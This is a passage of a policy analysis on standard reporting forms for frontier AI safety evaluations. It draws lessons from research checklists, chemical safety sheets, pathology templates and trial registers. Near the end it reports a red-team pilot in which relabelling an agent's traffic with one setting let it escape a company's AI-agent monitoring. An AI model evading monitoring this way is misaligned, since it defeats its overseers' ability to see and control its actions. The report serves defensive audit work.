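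SecureBio's rules on withholding are also fairly strict. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio itself decides to withhold hazardous biological details. It states whether each redaction materially affects its conclusions. Its principles do not include the other details that a "withheld" entry would need, such as who required the redaction and who holds the full text.

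SecureBio has no domain list, which makes sense for an organisation that works on biology. But it also decides which aspects of biology are relevant enough to mention. It publishes its own report only where it considers public disclosure appropriate, so a reader who finds no SecureBio report on a model can't conclude that SecureBio never tested it. A short public notice for every completed assessment, even when all the findings are withheld, would let readers know which models SecureBio has assessed.

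### Guidance on how to run and report a test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two relevant voluntary documents. The first, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited comments on an initial public draft until 31 March 2026. International guidance from July still linked to that draft, which suggests no final version had replaced it by then.

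AI 800-2 has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is organised around one method of testing and doesn't list risks to test for. CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports, which the AAIMES Network recommends as an example. Using the template is voluntary, so evaluators don't have to fill it in if they would rather not mention a domain.

The second NIST document, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is much closer in form to the proposed template. It contains draft forms for describing datasets and models, and NIST intends to submit these forms to the international standards process. The model form has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. The evaluation field is optional in the basic version and "recommended" in a more detailed default version,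 where third-party evaluation remains optional.

A developer can leave a recommended field empty and still conform to the standard. For example, it could publish a form that names and describes its model and gives the licence and version details, but doesn't mention safety tests. The default version recommends a risk analysis only if someone has already publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or a similar one, so it doesn't recommend one for a new danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

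The draft could still be a good starting point, because it lets anyone write a "profile", a version adapted for a particular use. A profile can make optional fields compulsory and divide them into smaller ones, so a standards body could write one for advanced models with a required field for each risk domain. The draft's dataset form offers a small precedent for answering "not tested", since a developer can fill in the field on annotation (the labelling of data) by stating that nobody annotated the data. The profile would need a new rule for withheld material. Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to leave out proprietary and private information, but that advice doesn't include marking the omissions.

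The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network) has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. In February 2026, it agreed on a list of practices for automated evaluations, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July, the network published fuller guidance for outside evaluators in *Best Practice*.

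Under the July guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring and acknowledge any aspects they excluded. This is similar to the form's question about which parts of a domain a test covered. But like STREAM, the guidance applies only to tests that exist.

Evaluators should also keep records of the settings they tried and discarded, so that anyone who checks later can see how they arrived at the final ones. Otherwise, an evaluator could run a hacking test with six different prompts and report only the lowest score. The guidance recommends tuning the prompts on one set of questions and taking the reported score from another, which should typically be 20–30% of the total. With 200 questions, the reported score would come from 40 to 60 of them.

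However, the guidance doesn't cover trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, tests of models acting as agents, attempts to break safeguards, or measurements of how a model tends to behave. Much of the most important evidence on biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control comes from such tests. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule on when an evaluator should call a result inconclusive.

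The AAIMES Network suggests that instead of publishing dangerous test questions, evaluators can describe how they created and checked them, and perhaps give some harmless artificial examples. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer. The network wants openness to be the default, but it does not propose a standard entry for results that evaluators withhold.

### The four questions answered

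The table leaves out the New York and Illinois laws because they are not yet in force. Every entry except the EU code and SB 53 is voluntary for everyone, so a "yes" in those rows means that an organisation promises something or that the guidance recommends it. None of the six entries requires a public row for an untested domain.

| Law or standard | Fixed list of domains? | Entry when nobody ran a test? | Withheld material declared? | Answers public? |
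|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Yes, four risks, plus others the developer identifies | Signatories must test for all four; they must justify relying on an earlier model or using no outside evaluator | The AI Office gets the full text, apart from national security redactions; no duty to mark cuts in the public summary | A high-level summary at most |
| California's SB 53 | No, only a definition of catastrophic risk | No, though the report must cover the extent of outside evaluation | Yes, with the character of each redaction and the reason, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as summaries |
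| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | No | Partly: SecureBio states when its access was insufficient | Yes, including whether redactions affect the conclusions | Yes, when SecureBio publishes a report |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | No | No requirement | No requirement |
| Amironesei and Dunietz's template (draft) | No | No, an empty evaluation field still conforms | No | Yes, the form is for public documents |
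| AAIMES Network's July guidance | No | No, only the aspects that a test excluded | No | No requirement |

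## Have compulsory forms made reports more complete in other fields?

No full form is required anywhere in AI, so evidence on whether one would work has to come from other fields. Journals, chemical regulators and hospitals have all used compulsory forms, with results ranging from almost no change to a large improvement. On most journal checklists, authors show where in the paper they reported each item. On forms for chemicals and tumours, people must write something under every heading, even if only that the answer is unknown. Those forms are more like the one proposed for AI, but researchers have studied the journal checklists more closely.

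### The ARRIVE trial

The ARRIVE guidelines (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), published in 2010, set out what a paper on animal experiments should report. Many journals then endorsed them, but the papers hardly improved. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors for a completed checklist would be more effective.

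Researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015 into two groups. For 845 of them, the journal told the authors by email that the paper could not advance until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where they had addressed each item. It handled the other 844 as usual. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract of the trial report gives 762, which looks like a slip, because the results section has 672.) Two trained assessors then scored each paper without knowing its group.

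No paper in either group complied with all 38 subitems of the guidelines. The median paper complied with 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem. Only the subitem on animal husbandry, which covers things like food, light and temperature, clearly improved. It was reported properly in 52.1% of control papers and 74.1% of checklist papers.

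The checklist may have had a small effect elsewhere. Of the 38 subitems, 29 were at least slightly higher in the checklist group, 6 were lower and 3 were the same. These figures all come from the same papers, so the 29 gains are not independent evidence. But the researchers designed the trial to detect large gains in a single subitem, such as from 30% to 50%, and it could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points. For example, the share of papers explaining how the number of animals was chosen was 7.5% with the checklist and 3.5% without it. Even if that difference was real, more than nine in ten papers in the checklist group still left the explanation out.

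The most likely reason for the failure is that nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. An author could write "page 7" beside an item that page 7 didn't mention, and the paper would still go forward. The journal also didn't carry out the threat in the email. It never received a checklist for 31 accepted papers in the checklist group, but let them through after a second request.

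The request for page numbers may also have been a problem, because it gave researchers no obvious place to admit that they hadn't done something. A laboratory can easily add husbandry details at the last minute because it knows what it fed the animals, but researchers who never calculated how many animals they needed can't make that calculation after the experiment.

A later survey from Denmark, *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023), seems to support the trial's finding. It examined 250 animal studies from 2018, of which 18 claimed to follow ARRIVE. None of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, but some claims on the checklists were inconsistent with what the researchers had reported. By contrast, 96.8% of the 250 studies stated that they complied with the law on animal experiments.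 Kousholt and colleagues infer from this that researchers report what journals enforce, although a one-line statement about the law is also much easier to write than a full account of the methods.

### What the Nature journals did differently

In May 2013, the Nature journals began to require a checklist from authors in the life sciences. Authors filled it in while revising their papers, when they had good reason to satisfy the editors. They had to state whether they had taken certain precautions against bias, and where the paper mentioned them.

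*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares articles published in these journals before and after the change with articles on similar subjects from other publishers. It focuses on four things readers need to know about an experiment: whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment (blinding), whether the researchers left any animals out of the analysis, and how they chose the sample size. The table shows the share of articles on live animals that reported each one.

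| What the article reported | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| Animals left out | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| Choice of sample size | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
| All four, where relevant | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% |

The last row looks disappointing beside the others because reporting all four items is a hard target. If the items were independent, only about 8% of articles would have reported all of them (0.68 × 0.63 × 0.31 × 0.64 ≈ 0.08). By the same arithmetic, if each of the eight rows in an AI form were filled in properly 95% of the time, about a third of the forms would still have at least one bad row.

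An article counted as compliant if it described a precaution or stated that the researchers had not taken it. After the change, 117 of 182 articles complied on sample size, 90 of them by admitting that the researchers had made no calculation. On blinding, 115 articles complied, 73 of them by stating that the researchers had not used it. These admissions are the most relevant finding for AI because they are the closest equivalent in the journal studies to "not tested", and authors made them in large numbers once a form included the question and editors took an interest in the answer.

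The science also improved, though less than the reporting. The share of articles with an actual sample size calculation rose from 2% to 15%, and the share with blinding rose from 4% to 23%. Some researchers may only have started to mention precautions they had always taken, but having to write "we did not do this" may have led a few others to start taking them, which would be a welcome side effect in AI.

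This was not a randomised trial, and Nature's editors and peer reviewers probably paid more attention to reporting in general at the time, so the checklist was probably not the only cause of the improvement. The researchers also never saw the completed checklists, so they could not tell whether authors had filled them in wrongly or editors had let gaps through. The improvement was much smaller for experiments on cells and tissue, where the share of articles reporting all four items rose from zero to 3%.

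Two other analyses mostly point the same way. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, which scores papers by computer, shows *Nature*'s average rising by nearly two points over a few years around the checklist's introduction. The average for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published several reports urging more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compares *Nature* with *Cell*, and its findings are a little more cautious. Reporting of the animals' sex did not change significantly in either journal alone, so the checklist was probably not the only cause of the improvement across the two.

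Hair and colleagues attribute the difference from their own trial to editorial involvement. The Nature journals introduced their checklist across the whole organisation, and editors worked with authors on it, whereas PLOS ONE sent an email and did nothing with the reply. That seems right, but the Nature checklist also came at a later stage, covered fewer items and let authors simply answer "no". Nobody has run a trial that separates these explanations.

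### Journals that endorse CONSORT

A journal can also endorse a checklist without requiring authors to submit a completed copy. More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials in medicine, but according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, they typically do so through a statement in their instructions to authors. Some statements require authors to follow CONSORT, and others only recommend it.

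*The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* pooled 50 studies covering 16,222 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only 7. The biggest gain was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals reported it 81% more often.

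These are averages over very different journals, and the review describes the validity of the underlying studies as questionable. A journal that endorses CONSORT probably has more careful editors and attracts better trials. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a Cochrane review that used the same 27 measures and also had to rely on comparing journals that had chosen whether to endorse CONSORT.

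The forms themselves may also be unreliable. The 2019 study of the Nature journals cites research by Blanco and colleagues, who compared submitted CONSORT checklists with the published papers and found that they agreed in only one of six cases, a very small sample. The result is still consistent with the ARRIVE trial, where authors could submit any checklist they liked. More encouragingly, Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reports improve when someone checks them against the guidelines during peer review.

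### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and several of these now have compulsory forms. This field is the closest in subject to AI evaluation, since some of the same people write both kinds of report. The forms have produced a lot of data, mostly about what authors claim.

In 2019, the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to complete a checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their methods and results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions. Error bars show how uncertain a result is, and almost any experiment can have them. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so many of the "not applicable" answers probably meant that authors hadn't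 calculated error bars. About 40% of authors said that they had supplied their code, but for more than a quarter of those papers no reviewer confirmed it. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, and Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of the papers.

NeurIPS now requires authors to justify every checklist answer in a sentence or two, according to the version printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), and publishes the final form with the paper. If a paper has no checklist, NeurIPS rejects it without review. But answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection, as shown in the copy in *FormCoach* (2025). This combination is sensible because it makes authors answer without pushing them to lie.

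The form's one serious flaw is that "NA" can mean either "not applicable" or "not available". On an AI form, a text-only model that can't clone voices would get the same answer as a model that nobody had tested for voice cloning. Someone who reads the written justification may be able to tell which is meant, but a computer count of the answers would combine the two.

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, have had a reproducibility checklist since 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences. Authors reported 8 of 10 items more often than in a sample of papers from before the checklist. However, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because researchers checked the earlier papers by hand, while the later figures were the authors' own claims. After the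 initial rise, the rates hardly moved for a year.

About 46% of these submissions claimed to link to their code. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true figure for accepted papers could be about 33%, if authors overstated code sharing as often as they had at NeurIPS. They also found that papers answering "yes" to everything were accepted less often than the trend predicted, and they suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the compulsory form quickly.

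The conferences did not publish those early forms. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the forms to make authors more accountable, and the organisers of the 2025 EMNLP conference published theirs. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 of the answers. In the main part of the conference, authors who answered "no" were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. By Jinnath and Zhao's count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about their work's potential risks.

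In 281 of 1,809 main-track papers, authors contradicted themselves on the form by answering "no" to a general question and "yes" to a detailed one that depended on it. For example, they might say they had not used or created any datasets or software, then say they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the detailed questions after a "no" and rejecting empty explanations. Both would be easy to build into a form for AI evaluations.

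Word counts are a crude test, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. "The model produces only text" is five words long, but it is a good reason to mark the row for fake audio "not applicable". Still, the results give reason to doubt that requiring a reason produces a thoughtful one. Publishing the forms made it possible to count the bad answers, but authors who knew their forms would be published still gave them.

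At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues gave authors an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Authors submitted 234 papers to it. Over 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards found it useful, and the most common complaint was inaccuracy. The assistant was also easy to fool, because it became more lenient when someone rewrote the justifications with made-up details and left the paper unchanged. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes the more basic objection that such a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since someone who invented the results can fill it in as easily as someone who ran the experiment.

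STAI-X 2026, a small conference, went further and checked the code itself (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*). Its form had a row for every experimental figure and table, in which authors answered "yes", "partial" or "no" to whether others could reproduce the result from the submitted code. Authors who answered "partial" or "no" had to explain why, for example because the data was private or the experiment took too long to run. An AI agent then tried to reproduce the results, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

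The forms covered 133 results in 36 papers. The agent's checks were unsuccessful for 85 results, but it judged that 68 of these needed no action, partly because the authors had declared limits in advance. Reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers. The conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved problem, and the authors dealt with all 20 by fixing code, adding material or explaining what they had meant to provide. There was no control group, and some results were still unverified at the end. The rows came from the authors' own papers, so an experiment they had left out had no row. With a fixed list of domains, this would be a fairly good model for AI evaluations.

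### Safety data sheets and the ban on blanks

The Hazard Communication Standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.1200, requires American employers to keep a safety data sheet for every hazardous chemical at work, so that staff can look up what it does and how to handle it. Each sheet has 16 sections in a fixed order, including identification, first aid and toxic effects. If the manufacturer finds nothing relevant for a subheading, it must mark the sheet to show that "no applicable information was found". The instruction "Blank spaces are not permitted" appeared on OSHA's older model form.

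The standard also has detailed rules for withholding information. A manufacturer may keep a chemical's identity or exact concentration secret if it can support the claim that the information is a trade secret, but the sheet must state that the information has been withheld. The manufacturer still has to disclose the chemical's properties and effects, and since a 2024 revision it must replace a secret concentration with a prescribed range, such as 1% to 5%. In a medical emergency, the manufacturer must immediately tell the treating doctor or nurse the chemical's identity.

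An AI developer could follow nearly the same rules. A government institute holds the full text for the biology row of the Larch 4 form, much as the doctor can get the name of the chemical. Chemical companies have worked under such rules for decades, which weakens the argument that a compulsory "withheld" entry would expose too many trade secrets.

The ban on blanks has not made material safety data sheets accurate. Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995), in *Assessment of the Accuracy of Material Safety Data Sheets*, had experts review a sample. Only 11% were accurate on all four of health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. Paul and Kurtz (1994) looked at 678 sheets for products containing lead or ethylene glycol ethers, a group of solvents. All of these substances can harm reproduction, but about 62% of the sheets didn't mention any effect on the reproductive system.

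Those sheets had entries under health effects, but a manufacturer could list headaches and skin irritation there and omit infertility without leaving a blank. A rule against blanks can't catch this omission because the heading was too broad, as it would be for a "chemical and biological weapons" row that contains only biology.

Both studies are old, and OSHA has since standardised the layout and the classification of hazards, so today's sheets may well be better. But OSHA still doesn't approve sheets before companies issue them, so mistakes can last for years. Companies also still don't have to test their chemicals to write a sheet. They can truthfully write "No applicable information was found" for a chemical that nobody has ever studied, and a worker could easily read that as "no known harm".

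### Pathology reports

Cancer pathology has the most encouraging results. After surgeons remove a tumour, a pathologist examines it and writes a report, which the patient's doctors use to choose further treatment. The doctors need to know details such as the tumour's size, whether there are cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, and how many lymph nodes contain cancer. Pathologists traditionally described all this in prose. If a report didn't mention the edges, the surgeon couldn't tell whether they were free of cancer or the pathologist had forgotten to mention them.

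The College of American Pathologists publishes a template for each common type of cancer. Every required element has its own line with a fixed set of answers, often including "cannot be determined". A pathologist may need that answer when a tumour arrives in fragments and its edges can't be judged. The American College of Surgeons' Commission on Cancer, which accredits cancer programmes, requires at least 90% of eligible reports to contain all the required elements. Unlike the ARRIVE email, this requirement carries a penalty, because a hospital that misses the target puts its accreditation at risk.

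Idowu and colleagues (2010), in *Adequacy of Surgical Pathology Reporting of Cancer*, reviewed 2,125 reports from 86 institutions. About 69% contained every required element. At institutions that routinely used checklists, 88% of reports were complete, compared with 34% at those that didn't. Institutions that adopt checklists may be better organised in other ways, so the checklists may not explain the whole gap.

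A randomised trial in Wales gives stronger evidence that forms make reports more complete. Branston and colleagues (2002), in *The Implementation of Guidelines and Computerised Forms Improves the Completeness of Cancer Pathology Reporting*, found that form-based reporting increased the completeness of the data needed for cancer registration by about 28%. The Welsh forms followed the same idea as the American templates but used British datasets.

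Forms worked here when the ARRIVE checklist failed, perhaps partly because the pathologist's form is the report itself, so there is no separate checklist that could disagree with it. The reader is also a colleague who needs the answer within days and will telephone if it is missing. Perhaps most importantly, a pathologist has nothing to gain by hiding a bad result. AI developers do have something to gain, so a form alone is unlikely to make their reports as complete as pathologists'. An outside evaluator with a secure contract and no stake in the model is closer to the pathologist's position.

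### A table that showed what nobody had tested

In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) filled in the table itself. Its *Chemical Hazard Data Availability Study* covered nearly 3,000 chemicals of which companies made or imported at least a million pounds a year in the United States. For each one, the agency looked for public data on six basic subjects: short-term toxicity, long-term toxicity, effects on reproduction and development, damage to genes, harm to wildlife, and what happens to the chemical in the environment.

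The chemicals were some of the most heavily used in the country, but only 7% had a full set of data and 43% had none. The gaps became obvious only when somebody listed every chemical in a table with the same six columns, although in most cases nobody had hidden a gap in any particular document. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had reached a similar conclusion from a sample of 100 chemicals the year before.

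Later in 1998, the EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge with the Environmental Defense Fund and the chemical industry. Companies volunteered to sponsor chemicals, which meant summarising existing studies and then proposing tests to fill the gaps. Over 2,200 chemicals eventually had sponsors, some through a parallel international programme. The agency could also order tests of chemicals that nobody sponsored, but it used this power slowly. Its first such rule, in 2006, covered 17 chemicals.

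The table showed everyone which data were missing for which chemicals, which made it possible to ask companies for specific data. But the survey doesn't prove that a table of gaps leads to testing by itself, because the campaign group had already embarrassed the industry and the threat of compulsory testing gave companies a reason to volunteer.

It also had the same ambiguity as an AI report that doesn't mention a risk domain. The agency had looked for public data, so an empty cell could mean that nobody had run the test or that a company had run it and not published the study. Only the companies could say which, and the programme had to ask them for existing studies before it asked for new ones. The "None" beside DeepSeek's R1 in the Future of Life Institute's table was ambiguous in the same way.

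### What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares the seven cases where somebody filled in a form or a grid. It leaves out CONSORT endorsement because many endorsing journals don't collect a form.

| Case | Could the writer record a "no"? | Who checked the answers? | What happened if they were missing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARRIVE checklist at PLOS ONE | Not easily, as it asked for page numbers | Nobody | The paper went ahead | About one more subitem in 38 |
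| Nature journals' checklist | Yes | Editors, to an unknown extent | Editors could ask again during revision | Large gains, many of them admissions |
| NeurIPS and EMNLP checklists | Yes | Reviewers could look, but rarely tested the claims | NeurIPS rejects papers without a form | No firm evidence of better papers, and many thin reasons |
| STAI-X 2026 form | Yes | An AI agent and human reviewers | Unresolved problems blocked publication | All 20 problems closed, no control group |
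| Safety data sheets | Yes | Nobody before release | Possible penalties | Serious inaccuracies in the 1990s |
| Pathology templates | Yes | Colleagues who need the answers, and accreditors | Accreditation at risk | 88% complete, compared with 34% |
| EPA survey | The agency marked the gaps itself | The agency | Pressure to test | A large testing programme |

A form seems to need a way to answer "no" honestly, but that isn't enough. The forms used by the Nature journals and the pathologists had one and worked well, but safety data sheets also had one and were often wrong. In the successful cases, someone also looked at the answers while the writer still wanted something, such as publication or accreditation. At PLOS ONE, nobody looked at the answers, and authors lost nothing by leaving things out.

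The number of items probably also matters. Hair and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of the most important items would work better than ARRIVE's 38 subitems, some of which their own assessors couldn't agree on. A careful editor could check an AI form with eight rows, but a form that required the full STREAM description of every test would be much closer to ARRIVE in length.

These conclusions come from a handful of cases that differ in many ways, and only two of them, the ARRIVE checklist and the Welsh pathology forms, were studied in randomised trials. The successes may have come from fields where the writers already wanted to comply. Of these cases, chemical manufacturers most resemble AI developers, because they describe their own products, have money at stake and know things the reader doesn't. They also have the worst record on accuracy, so an AI form that banned blanks without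 checking the answers would probably produce inaccurate reports too.

One practical advantage for AI is that there would be far fewer forms to check. PLOS ONE was receiving about 44,000 submissions a year, and checking every ARRIVE checklist would have taken an enormous amount of work. Frontier AI companies together release perhaps a few dozen major models a year, even with a new version every couple of months. At eight rows per model, a small team could read all of the few hundred entries before release. Verifying them would be harder, though, because an editor can check a checklist against the manuscript, while someone checking "not tested" needs to see the developer's internal records.

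## How could a false or empty entry be found out?

In the form for the invented model Larch 4, the row for automated AI research reads "Not tested: no time", because the test takes 15 business days and the team had 6. Suppose the team did run the test, the model did alarmingly well, and somebody senior chose this false entry because it would attract the fewest questions. Nobody could detect the lie from the form alone, since an honest developer with 6 days would have written the same words.

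To catch a false entry, a checker needs a record that the developer can't rewrite after seeing the result. This could be an earlier document, such as a published test plan, or one held by someone else, such as a cloud provider's bill or the evaluator's copy of its contract. Medical researchers have long compared trial reports with earlier records. They have become good at finding omissions but much less successful at getting them corrected.

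### Comparing trial reports with the plans behind them

Researchers running a clinical trial should state beforehand which outcomes they will measure. A typical trial has one or two primary outcomes, which mainly determine its conclusion, and about a dozen secondary ones. The researchers enter these in a public register, which records the date. If they plan ten outcomes and publish only the four that came out well, a reader can find the missing six by comparing the article with the register.

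In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of autumn 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol (the full plan) dated before the trial began, and used the register entry if there wasn't one. Two researchers and a senior academic checked every outcome. Following CONSORT, they counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

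| Journal | Trials | With a public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 44% | 31% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 25% | 72% | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 82% | 70% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 71% | 65% | 20 | 16 |
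| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 96% | 47% | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 29 (43%) | 76% | 55% | 58 | 23 (40%) |

Of the five journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* did best on primary outcomes but second worst on secondary ones, so a carefully reported main result is little evidence that the rest of an article is as careful. Across all five, authors added 365 unplanned outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

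The team could count the missing outcomes only because the trials' plans existed. Authors had listed 818 secondary outcomes in advance, and 367 of them appeared nowhere in the articles. But fewer than half the trials had a public protocol from before they started, and one had different planned outcomes in each of two registers and a protocol. A register of AI evaluations would need to be the only official one and to keep every dated version, or developers could pick the plan that best matched their results.

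Each trial took one to seven hours to assess. Few readers will spend that long on one article, although editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that any interested reader could compare the documents. The team posted its working online and learned of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had identified.

Most of the problems went uncorrected even after they were found. Goldacre and colleagues sent letters about 58 trials, and the journals published 23, after a median delay of 99 days. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* rejected every letter. Both cited lack of space as a reason for missing outcomes, although the average article reported several unplanned ones. The *Annals* editors argued more convincingly that outcomes chosen at the start can turn out to be poor ones, but CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change.

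The researchers who ran the trials were hardly more receptive. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements, though they were judging replies to their own criticism. Some teams answered that they had not been trying to manipulate their findings. That may well be true, since confusion can leave the same gap in a report as dishonesty. Someone who finds a wrong entry on an AI form will often be unable to tell which of the two caused it.

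### Tracking overdue results in public

Some omissions are much easier to find, because software can compare a due date with today's date. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain trials to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register, within a year of completion. A team at the University of Oxford runs a public website that lists trials with overdue results. The site allows another 30 days for processing before it lists a trial as overdue, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. The team has to infer which trials the law covers, because ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't publish that information. An AI register could avoid this problem by showing a due date beside every planned test.

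Compliance is still poor. DeVito and Goldacre found in an early count that sponsors had reported 1,722 of 4,209 due trials (40.9%) by the deadline. According to a press release from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results at all. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show whether compliance has improved. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

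The law allows fines of up to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres. A year's delay could therefore bring a fine of about $5.4 million. Medical Xpress (2020) reported an estimate that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. Yet by mid-2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed only eight formal notices of noncompliance, and no fine beside any of them. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

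Campaigners have petitioned the FDA to do more. It responded by publishing its preliminary notices but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Publishing them may still help, because sponsors who received a notice took a median of three weeks to post their results, according to CenterWatch. Public pressure without the regulator seems weaker. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), the group behind the petition, used the Oxford data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some of them would probably have posted results anyway, so the campaign's effect may be smaller.

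An AI regulator could copy the inexpensive part of this system. A computer could flag every row whose promised test is overdue, and an official could write to the developer the next morning.

### Was "not tested" true?

AI has almost no equivalent of a trial register. Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks they audited. Their tool may have missed a few plans, but preregistration is clearly not normal practice.

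A register would make the lie about Larch 4 riskier. Suppose the developer's plan, filed in April, had included the 15-day test of automated research, due to start on 3 June. When the form later read "Not tested: no time", a checker could ask what happened in June. There might be a good answer, such as a broken test environment, but the developer would have to give it and keep it consistent with its other records. A developer that intended from the start to hide a bad result could leave the test out of the plan and run it quietly. The register works best against developers that decide to hide a result only after seeing it. The fixed domain list helps a little with those that plan to hide results from the start, because the omitted test would leave a visible gap in the plan that someone could question before testing began.

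An outside evaluator's contract is another record that predates the form. If the contract covered manipulation but the form lists it as "not tested: out of scope", the evaluator knows the entry is wrong. Readers can't check this, because developers usually grant deep access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Publishing only the scope clause would let them check, and would reveal few trade secrets.

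Test logs offer more direct evidence. Running a large evaluation uses computing time and leaves transcripts, scores and messages between staff. One set of transcripts can disprove an entry of "not tested", but to confirm the entry a checker would have to search everywhere transcripts might be. Even then, the search could miss runs that somebody had filed under another name. METR found a similar gap in a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it escaped monitoring.

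Staff can fill some of these gaps, since they know about tests that nobody wrote up. An evaluator could interview several people separately and ask whether anyone had tried the model on manipulation tasks. People will answer more freely if they can't lose their jobs for it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks, and Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to have similar protection from retaliation by the developer or their own organisation. They also note that a scheduled visit gives a developer time to select documents and influence how staff behave. Unannounced visits would reduce this problem, but they are harder to arrange at a company that has to vet visitors and supervise their access.

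None of these checks can prove that every "not tested" entry is honest. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and call the first the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, so although they might catch a false entry, they could not certify that there were none. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

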